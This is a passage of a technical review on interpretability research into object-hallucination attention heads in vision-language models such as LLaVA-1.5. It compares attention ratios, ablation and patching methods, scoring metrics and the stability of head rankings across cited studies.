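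According to the paper, that second treatment removes opposition to the word the model was about to write. It should, if anything, make "bench" more likely and leave the model's first choice unchanged, so the improvement must have another cause. Several weakened heads may interact, or the treatment may alter the vectors that later words draw on. Weakening the text route of random heads from the same layers would show whether sorting by sign matters.

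The text route is also a poor stand-in for language bias, because text tokens can carry information about the image. On POPE, Qian and colleagues found that most of the image information the model needs enters at the question tokens. Any head that passes this information on to the answer does so through its text route. For object naming, Kim and colleagues found that image information arrived mainly at the final token and the "ASSISTANT" marker before it, rather than at the question, but these are also text positions. A large text effect may therefore come from the image. One could check by changing the image and seeing whether the text route's contribution changes.

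Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for errors that both routes support. For example, if a horizontal edge in the photograph and the words "sitting on a" both suggest a bench, the routes agree and the intervention doesn't change the head.

A related method shows that we can learn little about the choice of heads from a better benchmark score. *CausalLens* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also splits heads into parts, one each for the image, the text and the system prompt, and strengthens the heads with a high "sensitivity" to the image. It measures sensitivity using the variance of the attention weights, which doesn't estimate a head's effect. The supplement calls this a "statistical heuristic" and relies on ablations to validate the chosen heads. On POPE's popular questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 88.2% accuracy with this method and 88.4% with Causal Route Gating,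 which estimates the effect of every head at every word.

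## Do the driving heads read text and neglect the image?

There is fairly good evidence that the driving heads attend mostly to text in LLaVA-1.5's captions, but little evidence that they cause hallucination by attending too little to the image. Together, these claims are the single-head version of a popular explanation for the invented bench, which is that the model has stopped using the photograph and is just continuing its own sentence.

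### Five times as much attention on text

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues found that their hallucination heads put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image. For the heads with the lowest contrastive scores, the ratio is 1.35, but the paper gives this number in a chart without stating whether text or the image gets more. It says only that these heads divide their attention "more evenly". Of the attention that goes to text or the image, the hallucination heads give 83% to text. The lowest-scoring heads give text 57% if it gets more than the image, and 43% if it gets less.

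Both groups give more attention per token to text than to the image. The image takes up 576 tokens, while the request and a caption of up to 128 tokens total fewer than 150. A head that attended equally to every token would have a text-to-image attention ratio of at most 0.26.

The comparison exaggerates how unusual the hallucination heads are. Heads with very low contrastive scores matter more for real objects than for hallucinated ones, so we would expect them to attend to the image.

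Sun and colleagues add a better baseline, the average over all heads. They report ratios of 5.1 for hallucination-sensitive heads, 2.4 for the average and 1.5 for "insensitive" heads. The main text of their paper describes a ranking by hallucinated tokens alone, but the appendix gives a different score, which also subtracts the effect on grounded tokens:

$$E_h=\frac{\text{mean drop}_{\text{hallucinated}}-\text{mean drop}_{\text{grounded}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{hallucinated}}+\sigma^2_{\text{grounded}}}}$$

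This is the contrastive influence score divided by a measure of spread, so it favors heads with a consistent effect. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the drops in probability. Using this score makes the list a closer check on Yang and colleagues' list than the main text suggests. It also means the "insensitive" heads, the bottom 20 of the ranking, are again heads that matter more for real objects. Since the two teams used the same model and nearly the same method, the figure of 5.1 shows that the result is reproducible, but it isn't independent evidence.

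In MiniGPT-4, the top three hallucination heads also favored text much more than the comparison heads did. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* similarly reports that, during generation, hallucinations are frequent where attention to the image contributes little relative to attention to text.

### Heads that work as they did in the language model

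Yang and colleagues suggest that the preference for text comes from the language model the VLM was built on. They gave Vicuna, the base model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same captions with a placeholder for the image, and compared how each head distributed its attention among the caption's words in the two models. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for LLaVA's top hallucination head and 0.63 for its top non-hallucination head. For MiniGPT-4 and its base model, Llama-2, the figures were 0.93 and 0.59. Sun and colleagues averaged over whole groups of heads in LLaVA, rather than comparing single heads, and found a smaller gap, with 0.81 for the sensitive heads and 0.69 for the insensitive ones.

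Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning and tracked how much the attention maps changed from their initial state. Over about 5,000 steps, the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than the top three non-hallucination heads.

Part of the difference in similarity may just restate the difference in image attention. Suppose a head compares words exactly as it did in Vicuna. In LLaVA, the softmax also covers the image tokens, so the weights on the words shrink:

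$$A^{\text{LLaVA}}_{ij}=(1-m_i)\,A^{\text{Vicuna}}_{ij},$$

where $m_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the image at word $i$ (ignoring the placeholder). If this share is the same at every word, the similarity is still 1. If the head turns to the image at "phone" but not at "a", the similarity falls, although the head reads text as it always did.

Inheritance also doesn't explain why a head would cause hallucination. Heads that keep a sentence grammatical would be inherited too, and tuning would probably change them little. Yang and colleagues don't report how similar L31H4, the text-heavy head that has no influence on hallucination, is to Vicuna. If its similarity were as high as 0.84, resemblance to Vicuna would not distinguish harmful heads from harmless ones.

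### Less text or more image

Attention ratios provide only correlational evidence, so Yang and colleagues also changed the attention weights. On 500 COCO images, they multiplied the hallucination heads' text attention by factors from 1 down to 0 and, in a separate test, their image attention by factors from 1 up to 3.5. Reducing text attention lowered CHAIRi more than the same change in random heads did. Raising image attention had no such effect.

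If the ratio itself caused the error, the second change should have helped too. Multiplying the image weights by 3.5 lowers the ratio from 4.75 to 1.36, close to that of the non-hallucination heads, but the model still hallucinated. These heads are therefore more likely to cause hallucination through something they take from the text than through too little attention to the image.

Yang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They argue that text token vectors contain directions that no combination of image vectors can reproduce, so changing the image weights can't remove the textual content. As evidence, they report a "projection distance" of 3,636 from the image vectors to the text space and 15,689 from the text vectors to the image space.

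The formula they print doesn't measure a distance, however. With $S$ as the matrix of vectors that span one space and $X$ as the vectors from the other, it is

$$\lVert S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}X\rVert_F,$$

which is the size of the part of $X$ that lies inside the space. The distance would be the size of what is left over, $X-S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}X$. For the vector (3, 4) and a space consisting of the first axis, the printed formula gives 3, while the distance is 4. If the team computed what they printed, the larger number means that a large part of the text vectors can be reproduced from image vectors. Both numbers also grow with the number and length of the vectors, so they aren't comparable without some normalization.

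A simpler explanation needs no geometry. With a factor $\alpha$ on the text weights and $\beta$ on the image weights, the head's result is

$$r=\alpha\sum_{j\in\text{text}}A_jv_j+\beta\sum_{j\in\text{image}}A_jv_j+\sum_{j\in\text{system}}A_jv_j .$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 deletes the text part, while setting $\beta$ to 3.5 leaves it at full strength because the method doesn't rescale the weights to sum to one. If the text part promotes "bench", only the first change removes that effect. The second would help only if the head's image part suppressed "bench", and the image part apparently has little effect.

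In other layers, raising image attention works very well. Jiang and colleagues increased it in every head of a block of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Layers are numbered from 0, and all figures are percentages.

| Layers changed | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

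From layer 19 on, the change makes almost no difference to CHAIRs. Many of Yang and colleagues' heads lie in the later layers, which may be one reason giving them more of the image didn't help. The two interventions also differ. Jiang and colleagues add to the attention scores before the softmax, so any attention the image gains is taken from text and system tokens, and their result can't separate the two effects. Several of their example captions also become shorter.

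Sun and colleagues did find that raising the image weights in their 20 sensitive heads reduced hallucination. Hallucination was lowest when they multiplied these weights by 3.5, and the model began to fail above 12.5. They seem to have tested these values with the text weights already cut to a tenth, so more image attention may help only when text attention is also reduced.

Cutting the heads' attention to text may weaken the model's general abilities, though the two teams' results differ. On MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, Yang and colleagues report that deactivating the heads they identified raised LLaVA's score from 31.4 to 34.3. When Sun and colleagues ran the same method with a slightly different threshold, the score fell from 27.6 to 23.5, and the score on the knowledge part fell from 14.5 to 8.2.

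### Text attention doesn't pick out the driving heads

We can't find hallucination heads by looking for heads that favor text, even if most hallucination heads do. L31H4 is one counterexample, and Yang and colleagues call reliance on text a symptom of hallucination heads rather than a criterion for identifying them.

The copying heads that Rudman and colleagues found do not clearly fit the theory. They should prefer text strongly if any heads do, but their attention had no clear pattern. For naming real objects, Kim and colleagues found that ranking heads by their attention to the image was a less reliable way to judge their contribution than estimating it directly. A head can attend heavily to the image without passing on anything that affects the word the model produces.

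### Two studies of neighboring layers

Two studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B seem to contradict each other on whether the model attends less to the image when it hallucinates. Both average attention over all heads in a layer, so they test this for the model as a whole.

Jiang and colleagues measured image attention at 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words in captions of 2,000 COCO images. They averaged it over the heads in each layer, then added the averages for layers 5 to 18. The sum was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or an average of about 12% and 9% of the attention in each layer. They also found lower sums for hallucinated words in three other models, though the difference was only 7% in Shikra.

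*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects in captions of 500 COCO images. The comparison covered layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is highest. Its supplement reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B.

The smaller sample doesn't explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues' test statistic corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. With a quarter of the images, a gap that large would still give a $t$ value of around 16, far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

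The two results can both be right because they concern different layers. Wang and colleagues count layers from 1 and Jiang and colleagues count from 0, so layers 20 to 27 in Wang and colleagues' paper are layers 19 to 26 in Jiang and colleagues' paper. Jiang and colleagues treat this block as a separate stage and base their claim on the 14 layers before it. The gap exists in those earlier layers and has closed by the later block.

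The supplement goes further and describes the attention curves for real and hallucinated objects as highly similar through the whole network. But it plots them on an axis from 0 to 1, where a gap between 0.12 and 0.09 would be hard to see. Wang and colleagues' test of hallucination detectors also suggests that the earlier gap is there. A detector based on layers 5 to 18 found 72% of the hallucinated objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. About a fifth of the object mentions in their captions were hallucinated, so flagging mentions at random would have been right much less often, unless the test used equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects.

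Individual heads can also behave differently even when the averages are equal. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network to recognize hallucinated words from the image attention of each head separately. The network reached an AUROC of 87.3% using only layers 19 to 26, compared with 90.2% using layers 5 to 18. Some heads in layers 19 to 26 must therefore attend differently at hallucinated words, even though the average hardly changes.

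### What the model attends to

Wang and colleagues argue that the content of the attended patches matters more than the amount of attention. They applied the logit lens to the three most-attended image tokens, reading off the vocabulary word closest to each token's vector. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the patches gave word pieces such as "suit" and "lug". When it invented a handbag, the attended region gave "bottle". A detector that checks whether the patches match the word reached an F1 of 0.79, versus 0.68 for one based on the amount of attention.

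Wang and colleagues then covered the most attended patches and had the model write a new caption. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, such as a "bowl" apparently prompted by a round, ceramic-like area. The rest, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, came back, and the model's attention moved to other patches. They attribute the first group to unclear visual evidence and the second to the model's prior about the scene.

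The ratio of two to one is probably too favorable to the visual explanation. A new caption may never reach the sentence in which the bowl appeared, which keeping the caption fixed up to "bowl" would prevent. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often an object disappears after they cover random patches. But if even a third of hallucinations start from a misread patch, then some driving heads should be reading the image at that moment and passing on wrong information, and a search for heads that neglect the image would miss them.

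### Late words get less image attention

Like Sandhu and colleagues' shortlist, the gap Jiang and colleagues found may only reflect that hallucinated words come later in the caption, where image attention is lower anyway. *IKOD* (2025) found that, across eight models, hallucinated mentions came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than grounded ones, and their image attention was 0.1% to 9.7% lower.

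This can produce a gap where none exists, or reverse a real one. In the invented example below, hallucinated words get slightly more image attention than real ones at both points in the caption.

| | Image attention, early words | Image attention, late words | Share of words that are early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.14 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.128 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.15 | 0.09 | 25% | 0.105 |

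The overall average is still lower for the hallucinated words because most of them come late. *HaloProbe* (2026) found this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in real captions. Hallucinated words received more image attention than correct ones at the same position, but less when averaged across all positions. Jiang and colleagues' statistical tests don't match words by position, so the gap they found may be partly or wholly due to where the words occur.

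The same applies to Wang and colleagues' result. If image attention in their layers also falls as a caption goes on, equal averages imply that hallucinated words get more image attention than real words at the same position.

Changing the prompt can also separate position from hallucination. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to name the smallest or least obvious objects first. The model then hallucinated much earlier in the caption, and detectors based on how much it attends to the image did worse than those based on its internal representations.

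A word's position in the caption doesn't directly distort the ratios of 4.75 and 1.35, because both groups of heads process the same captions. But the contrastive score may favor heads that matter more late in a caption, and those heads are likely to draw on the text written so far. The preference for text would then come partly from how the heads were selected. Recomputing the score with words matched by position would show how much of the preference remains.

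### Attention that goes nowhere in particular

Many heads give most of their attention to a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the input. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites work reporting that the system tokens often receive over 70% of a VLM's attention.

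Yang and colleagues leave system tokens out of their ratio for this reason. That is sensible, but the ratio then doesn't show how much of a head's total attention goes to the image and the other text combined. A head that puts 95% on the system tokens, 4.1% on other text and 0.9% on the image has nearly the same ratio as a head that puts 82% on text and 18% on the image.

Sun and colleagues' definition assigns every token to a modality, so system tokens presumably count as text. If they receive 70% of the attention, the ratio must be at least 70 to 30, or 2.3, which is close to the 2.4 reported for the average head. The definition also sums attention from all positions, including words such as "the", where Wang and colleagues found little attention to the image. The figures of 5.1 and 4.75 may therefore measure different things.

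The image also contains attention sinks. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) reports that when the image was completely black, fewer than 10% of the image tokens still accounted for more than half of the image's estimated relevance. *HaloProbe* suggests that such tokens may explain the extra image attention at hallucinated words, in which case high image attention does not show that the model is using the image.

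Chan and colleagues tested whether attention to system tokens does harm. In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they moved all of it to the image, to the question, or to both in proportion to the attention each already had. They used only yes/no questions, which the model tends to answer with "yes". The table shows the results, in percentages, on HallusionBench, where "yes" is correct for 42.2% of the questions.

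| Attention moved | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 89.8 |
| From system to text | 58.0 | 39.1 |
| From system to image | 51.5 | 65.8 |
| From text to image | 47.2 | 83.4 |

Giving more attention to text helped most, the opposite of what the theory of text-heavy heads predicts. Simply deleting the system attention changed accuracy by 0.1 points. The methods ranked in the same order on four other benchmarks, but on MME, where many questions are about whole scenes or famous landmarks, moving attention to text lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 61.3%.

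These gains may not come from better use of the input. Answering "no" every time would score 57.8% on HallusionBench, almost as much as the best intervention. On NaturalBench, half of the correct answers are "yes". The published figures for moving system attention to both text and image imply that the model's rate of answering "yes" fell from 96% to 83% on those questions and from 75% to 51% on the rest. Sensitivity ($d'$), which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question, fell from 1.05 to 0.93. The model therefore answered "yes" less often without getting better at telling when "yes" was correct.

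The experiment provides even less evidence about captions, where most of the text is the model's own output. Its only text was the user's question, which names the object to be checked. The experiment also changed whole layers, so it can't show what single heads do with the text they attend to.

### Measuring what a head takes from the image

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, because the head multiplies the two. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to text tokens whose value vectors have length 1, and 20% to image tokens whose value vectors have length 6. If the vectors within each group point the same way, the text part of the output has length 0.8 and the image part has length 1.2, so the image part is larger even though text gets four times as much attention. Cheng and colleagues' split into an image route and a text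 route avoids this problem, but it still doesn't account for the image information that text tokens can carry.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that covers both cases in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*. They run the model on the same text with and without the image and compare each head's output:

$$\text{VHD}_h=\lVert r_h(\text{image and text})-r_h(\text{text only})\rVert .$$

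Suppose a head attends only to the word "phone" in the caption, and the vector at that word already contains details of the photograph. Its image attention is zero, but its output changes when the image is removed, so its divergence is high. L31H4 could be a head of this type, or it could have a divergence near zero, and we can't tell which from its attention weights.

The measure has two weaknesses. Removing the image also removes any attention sinks in it, and the attention they received goes to other tokens. A head's output can therefore change even if it used nothing from the image. Swapping in a different photograph would be a milder comparison, since both runs would then have the same number of image tokens. Heads with large outputs also tend to have large divergences, so comparing heads would require dividing each head's divergence by the size of its output.

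A high divergence also doesn't mean that a head helps the model answer correctly. A head that passes on the horizontal edge behind the woman depends completely on the photograph, but it may still cause the model to hallucinate the bench. Divergence could, however, test whether the hallucination heads ignore the image more directly than attention weights can. If they do ignore it, their output at "bench" should stay nearly the same when the image is removed. If their output changes as much as that of other heads in the same layers, then the 83% of their attention that goes to text may be giving them information about the image that the text tokens already carry.

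## How the list of heads depends on the measurement

Different experiments locate the heads that cause hallucination in different parts of the network. If each head had one fixed effect on hallucination, any sound method would find roughly the same heads.

| Study | Models | Task | Intervention | Outcome measured | Unit | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and five others | Captions | Zero ablation | Drop in probability, hallucinated minus grounded words | Head | Middle and late layers |
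| Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions | Removing one head | Drop in probability | Head | Middle and upper layers |
| Sandhu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions | Attention shortlist, then ablation | Change in log probability of hallucinated words | Head | 19 of 32 layers |
| The MACI team | Five VLMs | Questions with a false premise | Activation from a neutral question | Log probability of the false answer minus that of the factual one | Head | Middle and deep layers |
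| Rudman and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL, Janus-Pro | False counts in the prompt | Mean over the tokens of the same input | Share of copied counts that become correct | Head | Layer 0 and middle layers |
| Kim and colleagues | Ten VLMs | Naming an object that is present | Mean keys and values, many heads at once | Logit of the right word | Head | Middle and late layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Five VLMs | Yes/no questions | Noise on the image, then restoration | Logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one | Sublayer | Early layers and both ends |

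### Why the depths differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the papers summarize their results. The ten heads that Rudman and colleagues removed from LLaVA-OneVision include L11H15, L14H9 and L17H22, and removing L11H15 alone corrected 28% of the copied counts. Liu and colleagues list the three strongest hallucination components in each of their five models. Of these 15, three lie in the first tenth of the network, seven between 18% and 49% of the way through, and five in the last tenth, so "early layers and both ends" describes them only loosely.

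The task explains part of the remaining difference between the lists. A false count is a token in the prompt, so a head in layer 0 can read it. When the model invents a bench, no earlier token is "bench", so the model has to form the idea from the photograph and the sentence, which takes several layers.

The scores also differ for early heads. If removing a head in layer 0 disturbs everything after it, "bench" and "phone" both become less likely, and the contrastive score of Yang and colleagues is near zero. Their method could therefore miss an early head that strongly affects both kinds of word. Rudman and colleagues subtract nothing, so such a head can reach the top of their list if the model happens to give the true count after the disturbance.

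Their form of mean ablation may also bias the search toward layer 0. In LLaVA-OneVision, each text token in L0H3 attends mostly to itself and its near neighbors, so the head's output probably differs a lot from one token to the next, and averaging removes those differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because random heads from the same layers had little effect. Still, the search is worth repeating with each head's output replaced by its output on "Describe the 3 waterlilies", which differs from the misleading prompt by a single token.

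The list of heads also depends on the tokens at which the researcher makes the change, as the comparison with Lietzow and colleagues' search at the last token showed. The MACI team's equation doesn't specify these positions, so we can't tell whether their search could have found a head that reads the false premise early.

The choice of unit also affects which depths appear to matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda restored the MLPs of GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts. Restoring five neighboring MLPs together gave a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. They suspect that joint restoration inflates such peaks because the layers interact. The heads in an attention sublayer also act together, so the sublayer with the largest effect may not contain the strongest single head.

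### Four ways to score the same two heads

Suppose removing head A lowers a hallucinated word's probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and removing head B lowers a different hallucinated word's probability from 0.02 to 0.01. To calculate the logit difference, assume one other word has all the remaining probability in each case.

| Score | Head A | Head B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | 0.10 | 0.01 | A |
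| Drop in log probability | 0.12 | 0.69 | B |
| Drop in logit difference | 0.81 | 0.70 | A |
| Answers changed | 0 | 0 | Neither |

By probability, A matters ten times as much as B. By log probability, B matters about six times as much as A, because removing B halves its word's probability, while removing A lowers its word's probability by only a ninth. By logit difference, their effects are similar. Neither removal changes the answer, since A's word stays well ahead of its rival and B's word was not the most likely word even before the removal.

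The reason lies in the softmax. If a head's removal changes a word's logit $z$ by a small amount and leaves the other logits alone, then

$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z,\qquad \Delta\log p\approx(1-p)\,\Delta z .$$

The same change in the logit has the largest effect on the probability when $p$ is near 0.5, and the largest effect on the log probability when $p$ is near 0. A search by probability therefore gives extra weight to heads that act where the model assigns each of two words a probability near 0.5, while a search by log probability, like that of Sandhu and colleagues, gives extra weight to heads that act on unlikely words.

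This difference may be modest in captions, because a model that always picks the most probable token rarely writes a noun to which it gave a probability as low as 0.02. More extreme cases can arise when the researcher supplies the answers, as in MACI, because the model may assign one of them a very low probability.

The logit difference cancels any effect that raises both words' logits equally, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend it. When each answer is a single token, MACI's difference in log probability equals the logit difference, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same number. But the result depends on which word is used for comparison. A head might raise "bench" relative to "wall" and have no effect on "bench" relative to "chair".

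Counting changed answers measures what a user would notice, but it misses changes in probability that don't change the answer. With two possible answers, a drop in the chosen answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 is counted, while a much larger drop from 0.90 to 0.55 is not. A head with a low score may therefore still have a large effect, but a high score, like L0H3's 49% in LLaVA-OneVision, is impressive.

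Probability is also a poor measure for finding resisting heads. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John, in which two heads are known to lower the score of the correct name. They altered the sentence so that the model no longer favored that name, restored one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The correct name had a probability of 0.03 after the alteration, so no head could lower it by more than that, and the cutoff for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the two heads, L11H10, lowered the probability by 0.022, so the probability measure missed it, although the logit difference detected it. A stronger alteration reduced the starting probability to 0.0005, and the probability measure then missed both heads.

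The captioning experiments have the opposite problem. If "bench" already has a probability of 0.95, removing a resisting head can raise it by at most 0.05. Even a head that strongly suppresses confident hallucinations would get a small score, and we would wrongly conclude that nothing in the model was suppressing the error.

### What the experimenter puts in the head's place

The replacements differ in how far they push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. An activation from another run is the mildest, because the head produces that output for some input. The combination can still be strange, since the patched head may carry information about a low wall while the rest of the network processes a photograph without one.

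A head may never produce anything like its mean output. If its output points one way for animals and the opposite way for furniture, for example, the mean is close to zero. Kim and colleagues preferred means because zero is arbitrary, but in this case the two are almost the same.

Noise on the image goes furthest, because it disturbs the whole network before the experimenter restores anything.

In the Mary and John task, Zhang and Nanda either replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which leaves an ordinary sentence, or added noise to that token. With the original sentence, the heads that copy the name into the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the word swap, they behaved the same way with the roles of the names exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had both removed information and disrupted the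 mechanism that reads it. Restoring the earlier heads that normally control where the copying heads attend recovered the full logit difference after the word swap (1.04, where 1 means full recovery), but only 0.49 of it under noise.

The two kinds of corruption produced different lists of heads. With probability as the outcome, the word swap detected one of the three copying heads and one of the two heads that oppose the correct name. Noise detected both opposing heads but none of the copying heads. Every head detected belonged to the circuit that earlier work had mapped by hand, so the main problem was missing heads. Noise also wrongly made L0H10 look harmful, although other evidence indicates that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise distorts early layers most because those layers receive the noisy vectors directly.

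That suspicion also applies to the early hallucination components in VLMs. Liu and colleagues used noise of the same relative size, and their strongest hallucination components include the attention in layer 0 of InternVL3-8B and in layer 2 of InternVL3-14B. These components could really contribute to hallucination, or their measured effects could have the wrong sign for the same reason as L0H10's. Swapping in a second photograph instead of adding noise would help to distinguish these possibilities.

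Noise can also change the apparent depth of an effect. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, restoring MLPs under noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible when a related name was swapped in instead. Across different group sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. In some arithmetic tasks, however, the swap gave the more concentrated result, so noise doesn't always exaggerate.

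The choice of which words to corrupt mattered as much. Changing the second "John" missed most of the copying heads, but changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique, because the patch then traced the names themselves. By the same logic, MACI's swapped questions trace what the question contributes, while noise on the image traces what the photograph contributes. The two experiments should therefore find different components even if both work perfectly.

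### Two correlations and the top 20 heads

Yang and colleagues tested how much two of these choices affect their contrastive scores. The scores from probability and from log probability correlated at 0.89, and those from zero and mean ablation at 0.96. (These are labeled as Spearman correlations in the figure but as Pearson correlations in the text.) They conclude that the approach is not very sensitive to the choice.

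These numbers are reassuring about the overall ranking. They don't contradict Li and Janson's finding that most of a component's apparent importance can come from the replacement value, because a different replacement could shrink every head's effect without changing the order. But like the correlation across sample sizes, they provide surprisingly little information about the 20 heads that the intervention uses.

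Spearman's correlation depends on the difference $d_h$ between a head's positions in two rankings of $n$ heads:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Swapping positions 1 to 20 with positions 21 to 40 in a ranking of 1,024 heads produces a top-20 list that shares no head with the original. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is still 0.9999, because only 40 heads moved, each by 20 places, so the squared rank differences sum to 16,000.

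This case is contrived, and real disagreements would be spread more evenly. As a rough guide, if the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.96 implies that about 15 of the top 20 heads appear in both lists, and 0.89 implies 11 or 12. The overlap could be larger if a few heads score far above the rest, or smaller if the heads around 20th place have nearly equal scores.

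A direct way to compare zero and mean ablation is to count the heads that appear in both top-20 lists. Two random lists would share 0.4 heads on average, so even ten would be far more than chance. The count is more useful alongside the overlap between lists made with the same method from two separate halves of the images. If the two methods share 16 heads while the two halves share 12, the choice of images matters more than the choice of method. That wouldn't be surprising, since the reported stability across sample sizes implies a correlation of only about 0.73 between independent sets of 500 images. The MACI paper reports an overlap between halves but not between methods.

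Some papers compare lists using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6. Liu and colleagues compared lists made with stricter and looser cutoffs and found values as low as 0.56 (the minimum in their table, though their text gives 0.60). Because all the lists come from the same measurements, a stricter list is a shorter version of a looser one. The index here therefore measures only how many components are near the cutoff, and it can't show whether new questions or another kind of corruption would give the same components.

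A good result on CHAIR doesn't show that the list is correct either, because the lower half could be mostly wrong with little effect on the scores. When Sandhu and colleagues used only the top 16 of their 32 heads, CHAIRs was about the same, at 24%, and CHAIRi was 9.9%, compared with 9.8% with all 32.

### The form of the answer

The ranking of heads can depend more on the answer format than on the images. Qian and colleagues got closely matching rankings from two sets of yes/no questions, even when one set came from a different image collection, GQA, but yes/no and multiple-choice questions about the same images gave rankings that hardly agreed.

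Qian and colleagues score a head by how much its output raises the log probability of a set of tokens $B$ within the head's own layer:

$$\log P\big(B\mid h^{(l-1)}+H^{(l,n)}\big)-\log P\big(B\mid h^{(l-1)}\big).$$

Here $h^{(l-1)}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer, and $H^{(l,n)}$ is what head $n$ adds to it. The paper calculates this quantity separately for the right and wrong answers, then takes the difference.

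For yes/no questions, the tokens are "yes" and "no". A head that always pushes toward "yes" helps when the object is there and does equal harm when it isn't, so it scores about zero on a balanced set of questions. The heads with extreme scores must therefore respond to the particular question, and the agreement between the two yes/no rankings doesn't come only from a shared bias toward "yes". In multiple choice, the model has to connect an object with one of four options. A head that turns "there is no bench" into the token "no" contributes nothing there, even if the same earlier heads detect the missing bench in both formats.

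The low correlation may also be partly due to the score, which measures only how much a head directly promotes the answer token. The formats might share heads that check for the bench and pass on the result, but this method would not detect them. Repeating the comparison with ablation would show whether the formats use different heads or differ only in the final steps.

Captions also differ from questions in that the model, not the user, names the object. Qian and colleagues wrote prompts that named some objects in the image and asked the model to describe others. They ranked heads by their attention to the right part of the image, first at the object words in the prompt and then at those in the answer. The two rankings were largely uncorrelated, so a model may use different heads to find an object when the user mentions it and when the model is about to mention it. MACI found its driving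 heads with questions that name the object, which is another reason not to expect them to be among the heads that cause hallucinated objects in captions.

### Real objects that count as hallucinations

The captioning studies also depend on COCO's labels, which are incomplete. If the annotators missed a handbag in an image and the model mentions it, the word is grouped with the hallucinations even though it is correct.

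The effect of such errors depends on the score. Let $H$ be a head's true average effect on hallucinated words, $G$ its effect on grounded ones, and $\varepsilon$ the share of supposed hallucinations that are really in the image. If the mislabeled words behave like other grounded words, the plain score becomes $(1-\varepsilon)H+\varepsilon G$, and the contrastive one becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)H+\varepsilon G-G=(1-\varepsilon)(H-G).$$

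Label errors then shrink every contrastive score by the same factor, which leaves the contrastive ranking intact, but they can change the plain ranking. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong, head A has effects of 0.020 on hallucinated words and 0.010 on grounded ones, and head B has effects of 0.018 and 0.050. With correct labels, A would rank first in the plain ranking, but the measured scores are 0.018 for A and 0.024 for B. The contrast was designed for another purpose, but it also prevents this kind of ranking error.

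Overlooked objects differ from other grounded objects because annotators are most likely to miss things that are small, blurred or half hidden. A head that helps the model make out small objects would matter more for the overlooked handbag than for the phone in the foreground, so comparing the two would make the head look like a cause of hallucination. Switching it off would seem to confirm this, because the model would stop mentioning the handbag. CHAIR would improve too, unless the handbag appeared in one of the human captions that CHAIR uses alongside the object annotations.

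Neuhaus and Hein's figure of 2.2% for POPE probably understates the share of supposed hallucinations in captions that are really in the image, since a model is more likely to mention an object that is there. Sandhu and colleagues call CHAIR "an incomplete proxy for visual truth". Checking by hand the words that CHAIR marks as hallucinated in a few hundred captions would take perhaps a day or two.

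### How much the estimates vary

Research on text-only models suggests that unstable lists are common. Much of it concerns circuits, sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's behavior when they ablate everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores change a lot with seemingly minor details of the ablation. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

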